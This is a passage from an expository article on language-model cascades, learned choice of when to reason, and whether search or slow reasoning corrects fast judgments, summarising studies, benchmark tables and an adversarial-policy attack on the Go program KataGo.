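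A good gate therefore needs a confidence score that predicts the small model's errors well and the large model's errors badly. Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.9 for the current model's answers. When the scores reflected only that model's errors, adding a third model gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. When they also reflected how many of the other models got the question wrong, that gain disappeared. On the maths benchmark, this change raised the scores' AUROC for the later models' answers from 0.67 to 0.93, and the gate went from 3.9 points better than random escalation to 1.1 points worse.

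The real scores in the study were much weaker, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models' own answers. A natural remedy, proposed by Jitkrittum and colleagues, is to train a gate to predict the difference between two models, but this gave mixed results. One such gate used the text of the question and answer. With two models, it had the largest gains on three benchmarks and the smallest on a fourth, but with more than two it overfitted badly.

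### Marking students' explanations

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested cascades on a realistic task. Khan Academy, an education charity, has a chatbot that asks high-school students to explain their maths answers, and a model must decide whether each conversation shows that the student understands a certain idea. Three experts had marked each of the 2,100 decisions. The small model produced a verdict and a confidence score from 0 to 100, and low-confidence cases went to a larger model in thinking mode. The table shows agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

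| Small and large model | AUROC | Escalated | Kappa: small alone | Kappa: cascade | Kappa: large alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.68 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

Only the Gemini cascade was clearly worse than its large model. Burleigh attributes this to the small model's confidence, which took just three values, all close to 100, leaving almost no choice of threshold for escalating cases. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so its cascade kept its accuracy but escalated nearly half of the cases.

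However, the Claude and Gemini results differ less than they seem to. The Gemini cascade closed about 60 percent of the gap between its two models, and the Claude cascade closed about half. The Claude result counts as "no detectable loss" partly because the test was too small to rule out a loss of up to 0.039. With Claude's better confidence score, a company could choose to escalate more cases and get closer to the large model's performance.

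The escalated cases were also hard for the large models. Claude Opus had a kappa of 0.819 overall but only 0.47 on the cases that Haiku escalated. Haiku was less confident on decisions where the experts had disagreed, so some of the escalated cases probably had no clear right answer. Even so, the cascade cut the median response time from 5.3 to 2.1 seconds, which matters when a student is waiting for the next question.

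### A second opinion from a weaker model

The next model in a cascade doesn't have to be larger or even better overall. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used decision models to check texts for five kinds of error. For each kind, the most accurate model judged first and passed the cases it was least confident about to weaker models.

This helped with invented facts, claims that contradict known facts, and claims that a source document doesn't support. With escalation rates chosen on separate data, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faulty and sound texts) rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The cascades then did about as well as GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, at 1 to 3 percent of its cost. Escalating about 20 to 30 percent of cases worked best, and escalating more eventually made the results worse.

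Escalation lowered accuracy on logical contradictions at every rate that Liu and colleagues tried. On broken instructions, its effect was too small to distinguish from chance, and the cascade stayed 7 points behind GPT-6 Sol. Overlapping errors help explain the failure on logic. When the best decision model or another decision model got a logic case wrong, both got it wrong more than half the time.

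### Handing over single steps of a task

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applied a cascade to each step of a longer task. Its agent did household chores, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away, in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. A smaller model, Qwen3-80B, proposed each action. If its average token probability was too low, GPT-5.2 chose the action instead. The smaller model also reasoned before acting, so it was fast only compared with GPT-5.2.

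When GPT-5.2 took over about 15 percent of the steps, the agent completed 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.2 alone. That difference is within the margin of error, but the cost of 400 tasks fell from about $45 to $16.

Handing over the same average number of steps at random reached 77 percent, so the confidence score accounted for only part of the benefit. The same was true in MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key and open a door. The small model alone succeeded 85.5 percent of the time, random handover raised this to 93 percent, and handover by confidence raised it to 95 percent. GPT-5.2 alone reached 99 percent, so the cascade did not match it here.

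In ALFWorld, most handovers came late. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model became less confident as it went further down a wrong path. A gate that triggers only at that point can still help an agent that is wandering between rooms, but it helps much less when the mistake is hard to undo, such as deleting a customer's files.

### Cascades with calibrated confidence

Calibration makes the confidence of different models comparable, and two studies from 2026 used this to design gates. Hao and colleagues sorted old questions into bins by the small model's confidence, then measured how much higher the large model's calibrated confidence was in each bin. They sent a new question to the large model if it fell into one of the bins where that difference was greatest. This method estimates q − p from confidence.

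With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the method beat RouteLLM's router on all five datasets, and calibrated confidence worked better than uncalibrated confidence. Averaged over all escalation rates, the method recovered 70 percent of the accuracy gap between the two models on the MMLU exam and 75 percent on the GSM8K word problems, while random escalation would recover 50 percent. But the comparison doesn't count the small model's computation on escalated questions, which is roughly a ninth of the large model's if computation is proportional to model size. The gate also performed worse under distribution shift. In a similar test with photographs, the recovered share fell from 80 percent on clear images to 54 percent in heavy artificial fog.

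Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, kept the small model's answer whenever its calibrated confidence was at least equal to the large model's average accuracy. This is the expected-gain rule with a fixed q and no penalty for thinking. It doesn't account for the large model usually being more accurate than its average on easy questions and less accurate on hard ones.

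Their cascade also doesn't always throw away the small model's answer after escalating. If old questions show that the small model corrects more errors than it introduces when it is the more confident of the two, the cascade combines the two models' scores, giving more weight to the more confident one. The averages over six multiple-choice tests were as follows, with cost measured simply as billions of parameters run per question:

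| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone (Ministral 3 8B) | 67.0% | 8.0 |
| RouteLLM | 68.0% | 17.5 |
| FrugalGPT | 68.4% | 20.5 |
| Large model alone (Gemma 4 26B) | 69.1% | 26.0 |
| Cascade using the margin between the top two options | 69.7% | 22.2 |
| Calibrated cascade that combines answers | 70.4% | 21.7 |
| Both models on every question, combined | 70.8% | 34.0 |

FrugalGPT and RouteLLM saved computation but were less accurate than the large model. The plain margin gate, which doesn't combine answers, got nearly half of the calibrated cascade's improvement over the large model. The rest came from calibration and combining answers, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Running both models every time was the most accurate method, so combining answers helps here.

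Zhang and colleagues also built longer cascades of image classifiers. Going from two models to four cut the cost by 39 percent and lowered accuracy by only 0.17 points. This may not contradict Bouchard, who let the search choose the best pair of models for each budget. Zhang and colleagues started every cascade with the same very small network and ended it with the same large one, and a pair with a stronger first model might have achieved much of the same saving.

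### When a cascade beats always using the large model

The break-even rule for repeated sampling also applies when the small model answers only once. If c(s) and c(l) are the costs of running the small and large models once, a cascade saves money only while the escalation rate r is below 1 − c(s)/c(l). It therefore saves the most when the small model is much cheaper and the cascade escalates few questions. For Zhang's pair, the limit on r is 69 percent. The cascade escalated about 53 percent of the questions, so it avoided nearly half of the large model's runs but saved only 16 percent of the cost. In Burleigh's study, Claude Haiku costs about a sixth as much as Opus, which puts the limit at 83 percent, and the cascade escalated only 7 percent.

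Accuracy depends entirely on the cases that the gate keeps, because an ordinary cascade gives the large model's answer on all the others. If the small model is right on a share p(k) of the kept cases and the large model would be right on a share q(k), the cascade's accuracy differs from the large model's by

(1 − r)[p(k) − q(k)]

This is positive only if the small model is better than the large one on the cases it keeps. That can happen when the two have different strengths, but if they come from the same family, a company should usually expect a slight loss. It can estimate the loss by running the large model on a random sample of kept tickets and counting those that only one model gets right, separately for each model.

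Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the cost of an error, L. The cascade pays if

(1 − r)c(l) − c(s) > (1 − r)[q(k) − p(k)]L

The Claude cascade saved about $7.20 per 1,000 decisions. Judging by the two models' accuracies, its kappa loss of 0.017 means about six extra mistakes per 1,000, though the true number could be anywhere from zero to more than twelve. If it is six, the saving is worthwhile only when a mistake costs less than about $1.20. A support desk that loses $2 on every misrouted ticket would then do better to use the large model for everything, unless the cascade's shorter wait is worth the difference to its customers.

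## Can a language model decide for itself when to think?

A language model can learn to choose whether to reason before it answers. Training models to do this has cut average answer length on maths problems by 40 to 53 percent without lowering accuracy. The reduction tends to be smaller in other subjects, and models often think longer because of features of the question that have little to do with difficulty, such as the number of answer options.

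### Two modes in one model

In thinking mode, a model such as Qwen3 writes an opening marker, its reasoning, a closing marker and then the answer. To turn thinking off, the software adds both markers to the prompt with nothing between them, and the model carries on as if it had already finished reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, point out that the two modes share the same weights and differ only in the prompt.

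When a model has a switch for turning reasoning on or off, the user or developer decides when it thinks. For the model to decide, its choice has to be part of its output. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) has the model start every answer with one of two control tokens, one for a short answer and one for long reasoning. The method first fine-tunes a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters on pairs of answers to the same questions. A large reasoning model wrote the long answer in each pair and a small maths model wrote the short one, and each answer begins with the matching token. This fine-tuning teaches the model to write both kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning then teaches it which kind each question needs.

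### A bonus for skipping thought

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, started by checking whether thinking was necessary. They had a model with 7 billion parameters answer the 500 competition problems in MATH500 16 times in each mode. On the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, it was about as accurate without thinking, and on the easiest level slightly more so. They therefore trained models to skip thinking as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the original model. Each training answer receives a score of

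A = δn + R − R₀

where n is 1 if the model skipped thinking and 0 if it didn't, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R₀ is the original model's success rate on that problem. The bonus for skipping, δ, was 0.05.

If the model's success rate on a problem is p without thinking and q with thinking, training favours skipping only when p + δ is greater than both q and R₀. The comparison with q is the expected-gain rule with δ in place of c/L. With δ = 0.05, skipping scores higher when p = 0.90 and q = 0.93 (0.95 against 0.93), but thinking scores higher when p = 0.60 and q = 0.80 (0.80 against 0.65). The bonus δ is the same however long the reasoning would have been, so skipping 300 tokens of thought raises the score as much as skipping 10,000.

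The original model almost always thinks before answering, so on its own it would produce no direct answers to learn from. The researchers therefore forced half of the training answers to begin with the closing marker and half with a word such as "Alright", which starts the model reasoning. They used importance sampling to correct for this forced choice. Both modes stay in the training data to the end, so the model can return to one it has mostly stopped using. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a related method called AutoThink instead adds an ellipsis to the prompt, which makes the model pick a mode at random.

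After training on 40,000 maths problems, the larger of the two AdaptThink models had these results:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Skipped thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.9% | 91.0% | 682 | 309 | 99.6% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 90.2% | 92.0% | 3,674 | 1,875 | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 (olympiad level) | 53.5% | 55.6% | 10,306 | 8,599 | 6.3% |

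So the model skipped thinking on nearly all of the school problems and hardly any of the hardest ones. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the extra maths training rather than from choosing when to think. Training the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, using a method that penalises length but never skips thinking raised its accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for AdaptThink. AdaptThink's advantage on that model was mainly in response length, which it cut by 53 percent, compared with 25 percent for the other method.

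With δ set to 0, so that skipping thinking earned no bonus, the smaller model still skipped it on 70 percent of GSM8K problems and 50 percent of MATH500 problems, and its average accuracy rose by 5.5 points. A δ of 0.1 shortened answers by 65 percent but left accuracy half a point below the original model's.

### Why ordinary training settles on one mode

Without such precautions, reinforcement learning tends to settle on one mode, which depends on the set-up. In AdaptThink's comparison, the model given ordinary training kept thinking on every problem, because that training never sampled answers without thinking. In Thinkless, the model shifted to short answers instead, and within 120 updates it was producing fewer than 10 long ones.

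Thinkless gives a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, slightly less for a correct long one and −1 for a wrong one. The standard algorithm averages the learning signal over all the tokens in an answer, including the control token that selects the short or long mode. The control token in a 5,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the weight it would get in a 500-token answer, so the model learns to choose the short mode much faster than the long one. Fang and colleagues corrected this by giving the control token a fixed weight of 0.001. With a weight of 0.5, the model settled on a mode too early and sent problems to the long mode before its short answers had time to improve.

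On a set of algebra problems, the finished model thought before answering about 26 percent of the questions. Its average token use fell from 3,029 to 1,144, and its accuracy fell from 95.8 to 94.6 percent. Accuracy fell more on MATH500, from 86.1 to 81.8 percent. On AIME, the model thought every time but still used less than half as many tokens as before, so part of the saving came from shorter reasoning.

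Fang and colleagues also tried a separate 7-billion-parameter model as a router. It sent only 47 percent of the AIME problems to the reasoning model, and the system solved 16.7 percent of all the AIME problems, compared with 27.3 percent for Thinkless. They argue that a separate router has too little information about which problems are hard for the reasoning model. But on GSM8K the router did slightly better than Thinkless (85.9 against 84.2 percent) and used fewer tokens, so learning from its own mistakes seems to help a model most on hard problems.

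### Changing mode in mid-answer

A model that decides at the first token whether to think can't change that decision later. Dai, Xin and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoThink* that misjudging a question then spoils the whole answer. They instead let the model reason every time and train it to leave out steps that only repeat the previous conclusion. With one small model, this pruning cut tokens on MATH500 by 41 percent and hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2 to 26.7 percent.

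*Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's KV cache to decide when the model should reason. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The researchers trained a small network to turn part of the cache into a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which takes almost no extra computation. If the score is above a threshold, the program opens a reasoning section. One version can also switch in mid-answer. It checks the score again at set points, then closes the reasoning section if the score has dropped far enough, or opens one if a direct answer is proving harder than expected.

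The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never thinks | 90.4% | 211 | 56.8% | 616 |
| Always thinks | 93.3% | 1,632 | 61.0% | 4,150 |
| Chooses once, at the start | 91.4% | 554 | 60.4% | 3,963 |
| Can switch in mid-answer | 89.2% | 273 | 57.8% | 727 |

Xing and colleagues emphasise that mid-answer switching used 5.7 times fewer tokens on MATH500 than thinking every time. But it was only one point more accurate than never thinking, and on GSM8K it did worse than never thinking and used more tokens. Choosing once whether to think kept most of the accuracy on MATH500 but saved less than 5 percent of the tokens. Thinking about a random selection of problems would have done about as well for the same number of tokens.

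Mid-answer switching was more promising in a 14-billion-parameter model, where it raised accuracy on MATH500 from 53.6 to 56.6 percent. That is more than half the gain from full reasoning, with 9 percent of the extra tokens. All of these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried three configurations and reported the one that scored best on the same test questions.

The labels used to train the difficulty score may explain the mixed results. A problem was labelled 0 or 25 if the fast answer was right, 75 if only the slow answer was right, and 100 if both were wrong. Of the 7,500 training problems, 860 were labelled 75 and 2,887 were labelled 100, so slow reasoning had also failed on 77 percent of the problems with a high label. A score trained this way mainly identifies problems that are hard in both modes. The same fault makes some cascades waste their escalations.

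### Choosing a depth at every step

An agent carrying out a long task has to decide many times whether to think before acting. It may need a plan for finding a thermometer, but once it has opened the bathroom door, it can walk in without further thought. In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built CogRouter, which chooses among four depths of thinking at each step. At the first depth, the agent acts at once. At the second, it describes its situation and the available actions. At the third, it also reviews its goal and past actions, and at the fourth, it imagines the consequences of several possible actions.

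The researchers first fine-tuned the model on successful runs in which each step used a randomly chosen level, so that it wouldn't start out using one level more than the others. Then, whenever the agent completed a task, the program rewrote the reasoning for each step at all four levels, keeping the action the same, and measured the probability the model gave that action after each version. Levels that made the model more confident in the action received more credit. The reward has no penalty for length, so the model learns to skip reasoning only because reasoning often adds no confidence.

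Yang and colleagues tested CogRouter with a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household chores (ALFWorld) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). The model completed 82.3 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 68.3 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning, and used 62 percent fewer tokens. After ordinary training, the model again relied mostly on one mode, this time the deepest, which it used for 77 percent of steps in ALFWorld. With CogRouter, it used that mode for 12 percent of steps and acted without reasoning in 55 percent. In ScienceWorld, it acted without reasoning in 49 percent of first steps and 95 percent of last ones. AdaptThink, which has only two modes, completed 63.0 percent of tasks with slightly fewer tokens than CogRouter.

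Using confidence as the measure is risky, since reasoning can also make a model more confident in a bad action. CogRouter reduces this risk by comparing levels only in successful runs. When the researchers included failed runs, the model learned to avoid being confidently wrong by hardly reasoning at all, and success in ALFWorld fell from 92.5 to 83.0 percent. The method also rescales the four confidence scores at each step before dividing the credit. If one level scores higher than the other three and those three are tied, the top level gets at least about 95 percent of the credit, however small its lead, so some credit must go to levels that lead only by chance.

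### When the fast mode starts to think

Turning thinking off doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on maths and tested them on 90 olympiad-level problems, with thinking turned off throughout. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 17 to 43 percent, but it also lengthened the average answer from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Words typical of thinking mode, such as "wait" and "hmm", became ten times as common.

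Most of the improvement seems to come from reasoning that the model could already do in its thinking mode. When Zhu and colleagues amplified the change that training had made to the weights, accuracy rose to 72 percent but never passed the 74 percent that the original model reached by thinking. The altered models also began to write the marker that closes a reasoning section without having opened one. In another experiment, the researchers took the small part of the activations that best separates thinking from non-thinking mode and reset it to its original values, which removed 75 percent of the gain in accuracy.

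Training a fast mode for accuracy may therefore turn it into a second slow mode, so a company should also measure tokens and response times. Zhang and colleagues checked AdaptThink for this effect by searching its direct answers for words that suggest slow reasoning. The share of answers containing such words rose from 0.9 to 4.2 percent in the larger model, and the researchers suggest giving these answers no reward.

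### Who decides in current products

ChatGPT's GPT-5 router broke down for part of launch day in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Users saw worse answers without knowing which model had written them. Within a week, OpenAI let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. In December 2025, the company made the fast model the default for free users, who could still select thinking manually.

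Anthropic lets Claude decide when to think. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude assesses each request and may answer a simple factual question directly but reason at length about a difficult bug. Developers can influence this choice with five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and at high effort it thinks about most requests that would benefit. The default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and high for most other models. Even max doesn't guarantee that Claude will think about every request. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort level also controls how much work Claude does on a request overall.

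Developers have less power to overrule the model than they used to. With Claude Opus 5, they could turn thinking off at high effort or below, but Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5 says this is no longer possible. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says the newer models also return an error if developers try.

Asking a model in the prompt not to think has also become less effective. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still deliberated at medium effort and above. Developers who want less thinking have to lower the effort level, and end users who can only type messages may have no reliable way to stop it.

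The only firm limit on thinking is a cap on total output tokens, which also covers the answer, so a model that thinks too long can run out before it writes anything useful. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, including thinking, so 500 tokens of thinking cost 2 cents. Anthropic advises developers to test any prompt wording on a sample of their own requests and compare how often Claude thinks, how long it takes and how good the answers are.

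### Scoring too much and too little thought

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, test for both errors at once. One half of the benchmark has easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. A right answer after t thinking tokens scores 1 − t/1000, and the score is zero from 1,000 tokens upwards or if the answer is wrong. The other half has hard puzzles and competition maths, where only accuracy counts. If E and H are the average scores on the easy and hard halves, the overall score is

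F = 2EH / (E + H)

which is always closer to the lower of the two. A model can't make up for poor reasoning with quick answers to easy questions.

| Model | Easy half | Hard half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not thinking | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 16.3 | 47.7 | 24.3 |
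| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 95.8 | 14.0 | 24.5 |

The best of the 33 models was o3. Qwen3-8B had almost the same overall score with thinking on as with it off, but for opposite reasons. With thinking on, it used an average of 1,588 thinking tokens on questions it could nearly always answer without any. All 33 models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's may do much better.

Choosing well when to think would help Qwen3 a great deal. Averaged over several sizes, the Qwen3 models scored 24.3 when they always thought, 46.9 with a router that judged each question simple or complex, and 61.2 with a router that always chose correctly. On easy questions, the models still used more than half as many thinking tokens with the first router as without it.

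Aggarwal and colleagues also ran AdaptThink, which raised one model's overall score from 24.5 to 38.3. It was the only one of the six combinations of model and token-saving method they tried that didn't lower accuracy on the hard half. It cut thinking on the easy half by 82 percent, but by only 37 percent on questions outside maths, so a model trained to judge maths problems doesn't fully carry that skill over to other subjects. Simply telling Qwen3 models not to overthink saved 23 percent of the tokens on easy questions without lowering accuracy on them.

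The benchmark makes deciding when to think easier than it usually is, because a model only has to tell two extremes apart. The easy questions are all ones that another model answered correctly eight times out of eight, and the puzzles are all of types on which a very small Qwen3 model with thinking beat a very large one without it by more than 10 percentage points. A support desk, by contrast, gets many tickets for which a little thought might or might not help.

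### Difficulty or surface features?

Models think more on harder problems and in longer tasks. AdaptThink's models thought more often at each higher difficulty level of MATH500, and CogRouter used its deepest level of thinking for 7.6 percent of steps in short tasks but 22.4 percent in long ones. The success of probes also suggests that models have some usable information about difficulty. However, hard problems tend to be longer and contain more conditions, so results like these can't show whether a model is reacting to the difficulty itself or to these visible features.

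Aggarwal and colleagues separated the effects of a question's appearance and its difficulty by changing the appearance without changing the difficulty. When they added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, models used about 42 more thinking tokens for each extra option. Models also thought longer when the answer was a number, even if it was a simple fact, and in four of the five models tested the extra thinking did not improve accuracy. Models thought longer about engineering questions than history questions, again without a matching benefit. The researchers suspect that heavy training on maths has taught models to treat numbers as a sign of difficulty.

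If a support desk's model behaves the same way, adding eight irrelevant queues to the list would add about 340 thinking tokens per ticket. Thinking too little could be much more expensive. The thank-you note with the stray invoices looks easy, so a model may answer it directly and miss the data leak. A company can check for this with pairs of tickets that look alike but need different amounts of thought, such as the same note with and without the invoices, and see whether the model thinks longer about the ticket that needs it.

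## Does slow reasoning correct fast mistakes?

Slow reasoning corrects a fast mistake when it uses information the fast judgment lacked, such as the outcome of a line of play or a customer's billing record. If it relies on the same judgment that produced the mistake, the mistake can remain. Both outcomes are easy to see in board games, because a program can play with its search on or off, and the result of the game shows which judgment was right.

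### How search corrects a first impression

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program and the forerunner of AlphaZero, uses a neural network that produces two outputs for each position. The policy gives every legal move a probability, and the value estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each output.

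Tree search then tries out continuations. Each trial, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest score:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / [1 + n(a)]

Here P(a) is the policy's probability for move a, Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The program repeats this choice until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the averages of the moves that led there. After many simulations (1,600 per move during training), it plays the move it has tried most often.

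Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. The move the policy rates most likely has a probability of 0.70, 90 simulations and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.18. Another move has a probability of only 0.05, but its nine simulations averaged 0.30, so it scores 0.35 and gets the next simulation. If its results stay good, it will end up with more simulations than the first move, and the search will have corrected the policy.

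But the correction depends on accurate value estimates. If the network wrongly rated the positions after the unlikely move at −0.20, that move would score −0.15 and the search would stay with the favourite. The search would need nearly 4,000 simulations before it tried the unlikely move again, and it would probably then reach another position that the network rates wrongly.

### Strength with and without search

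Go and chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who is D points behind can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

which is 0.24 for a gap of 200 points. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, which according to *truth from zero* (2017) is over 1,500 points above the best human players. When it simply played the policy's most probable move, its rating was 3,055. That is close to the 3,100 or so that a chart from Google DeepMind (2017) gives for the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui with the help of search. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

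A neural network's fast play can get much stronger if the network learns from a slow program. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the positions and legal moves in 10 million games, then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict those evaluations. To choose a move, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without looking further ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in blitz games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

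That figure somewhat overstates the network's strength. People have little time to think in blitz, and against other programs the network's rating was only about 2,300. It also had trouble finishing games it had already won, because many moves looked equally good and it could drift between plans. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the five best moves when all five had an estimated chance of winning above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed.

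Sometimes a network's quick judgment is better than an engine's search. In a chess fortress, the weaker side has fewer pieces but the stronger side can't break through. A conventional engine may keep counting the extra pieces as an advantage no matter how many moves it examines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) shows such a position, in which the paper's network finds the only move that draws and correctly evaluates the result as a draw.

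### A mistake that search inherits

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by training a second program solely to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a few of the attacker's own, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to prevent the capture.

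The attacker otherwise plays Go poorly, yet it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It could still win when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Search fails here for the reason given in the worked example. The capture is many moves away, so most simulations stop before it happens, and the network rates the ring as safe. The policy also gives a low probability to the move that would rescue the ring, because that move appears to achieve nothing. Once the capture is close enough, simulations reach it and the rules of Go override the network's rating, but by then it may be too late to save the ring.

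KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then trained new attackers. One won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which examined 4,096 positions per move. After the developer added positions from that attack too, another attacker won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 positions per move, by building a larger, longer ring. A program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network, lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker trained against it.

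The extra training made the attackers win less often than they had against the original KataGo. But it mostly protected the program against the shapes it had seen, while people find all such shapes easy to handle. These positions hardly ever occur in normal play, so the flaw didn't show in KataGo's ordinary results.

In the support desk example, the thank-you note's cheerful wording misled the classifier. It may also mislead a slow model that only rereads the note, so the slow model has to check the customer's page as well.

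### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

A language model can check individual steps of its written reasoning in subjects such as maths and programming, but elsewhere it has nothing like the rules of Go to correct it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reasoning works when steps are hard to check, using theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel.

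One of their three tests, HiToM, tells stories in which people move an object around a room and leave one at a time. The easiest questions ask where the object is. Harder ones ask where one person thinks it is, or where one person thinks another thinks it is, up to four levels deep. ToMATO asks about the thoughts and feelings of people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a wide range of social situations. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, and the two Qwen models can run in either mode. Their accuracy was:

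| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 55.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 48.1% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, not thinking | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 74.9% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped every pair of models on ToMBench, hurt every pair on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. On HiToM's deepest questions, DeepSeek-V3 was right 61 percent of the time, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right only 20 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent on HiToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3 percent at its highest. Effort made little difference to its results on the other two tests.

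Gong and colleagues then tried cutting the reasoning short. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they start to reconsider, so a program counted the uses of "wait" and, at the third, inserted a sentence telling the model to choose an answer by intuition. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on HiToM from 57.1 to 70.1 percent, and the other four models gained between 0.2 and 7.6 points. On ToMATO and ToMBench the changes were mostly negligible, though one small model lost 2.9 points on ToMBench.

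The researchers conclude that long deliberation leads models to replace good initial judgments with bad ones. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be the token limit. The researchers capped each response at 2,048 tokens where the model allowed it, and most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, or about 2,048 tokens. Many of those responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer. If so, an instruction to stop earlier would help simply by making the model finish.

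Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, it scored 70.6 percent on HiToM, far above its score with unrestricted thinking (48.1) or none (55.8). So reasoning helped this model as long as it led to an answer. On ToMATO, by contrast, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8 percent with thinking limited to 1,000 tokens, still no better than without thinking. A limit on output can't easily explain that result, so written reasoning probably adds little to this kind of social judgment.

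The two modes also got different questions right. Of the 240 HiToM questions at the deepest level, Qwen3-32B answered 107 correctly with thinking and 97 without, but only 58 in both modes. A gate that always picked the right mode would have got 146 right, or 61 percent, compared with 45 percent for always thinking. A few of those 39 extra answers must be lucky guesses, but the rest are correct answers that a system can lose by always replacing the fast answer with the slow one.

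### When longer reasoning goes astray

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues looked for more tasks of this kind by giving models larger and larger reasoning budgets. They found several on which accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer. In one, a model learns that someone has an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant probability that one of them is a certain variety, and has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is two. With more reasoning, Claude models became more likely to use the irrelevant number in a calculation. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better but tended to recognise a famous problem in the wording and apply its solution where it didn't fit.

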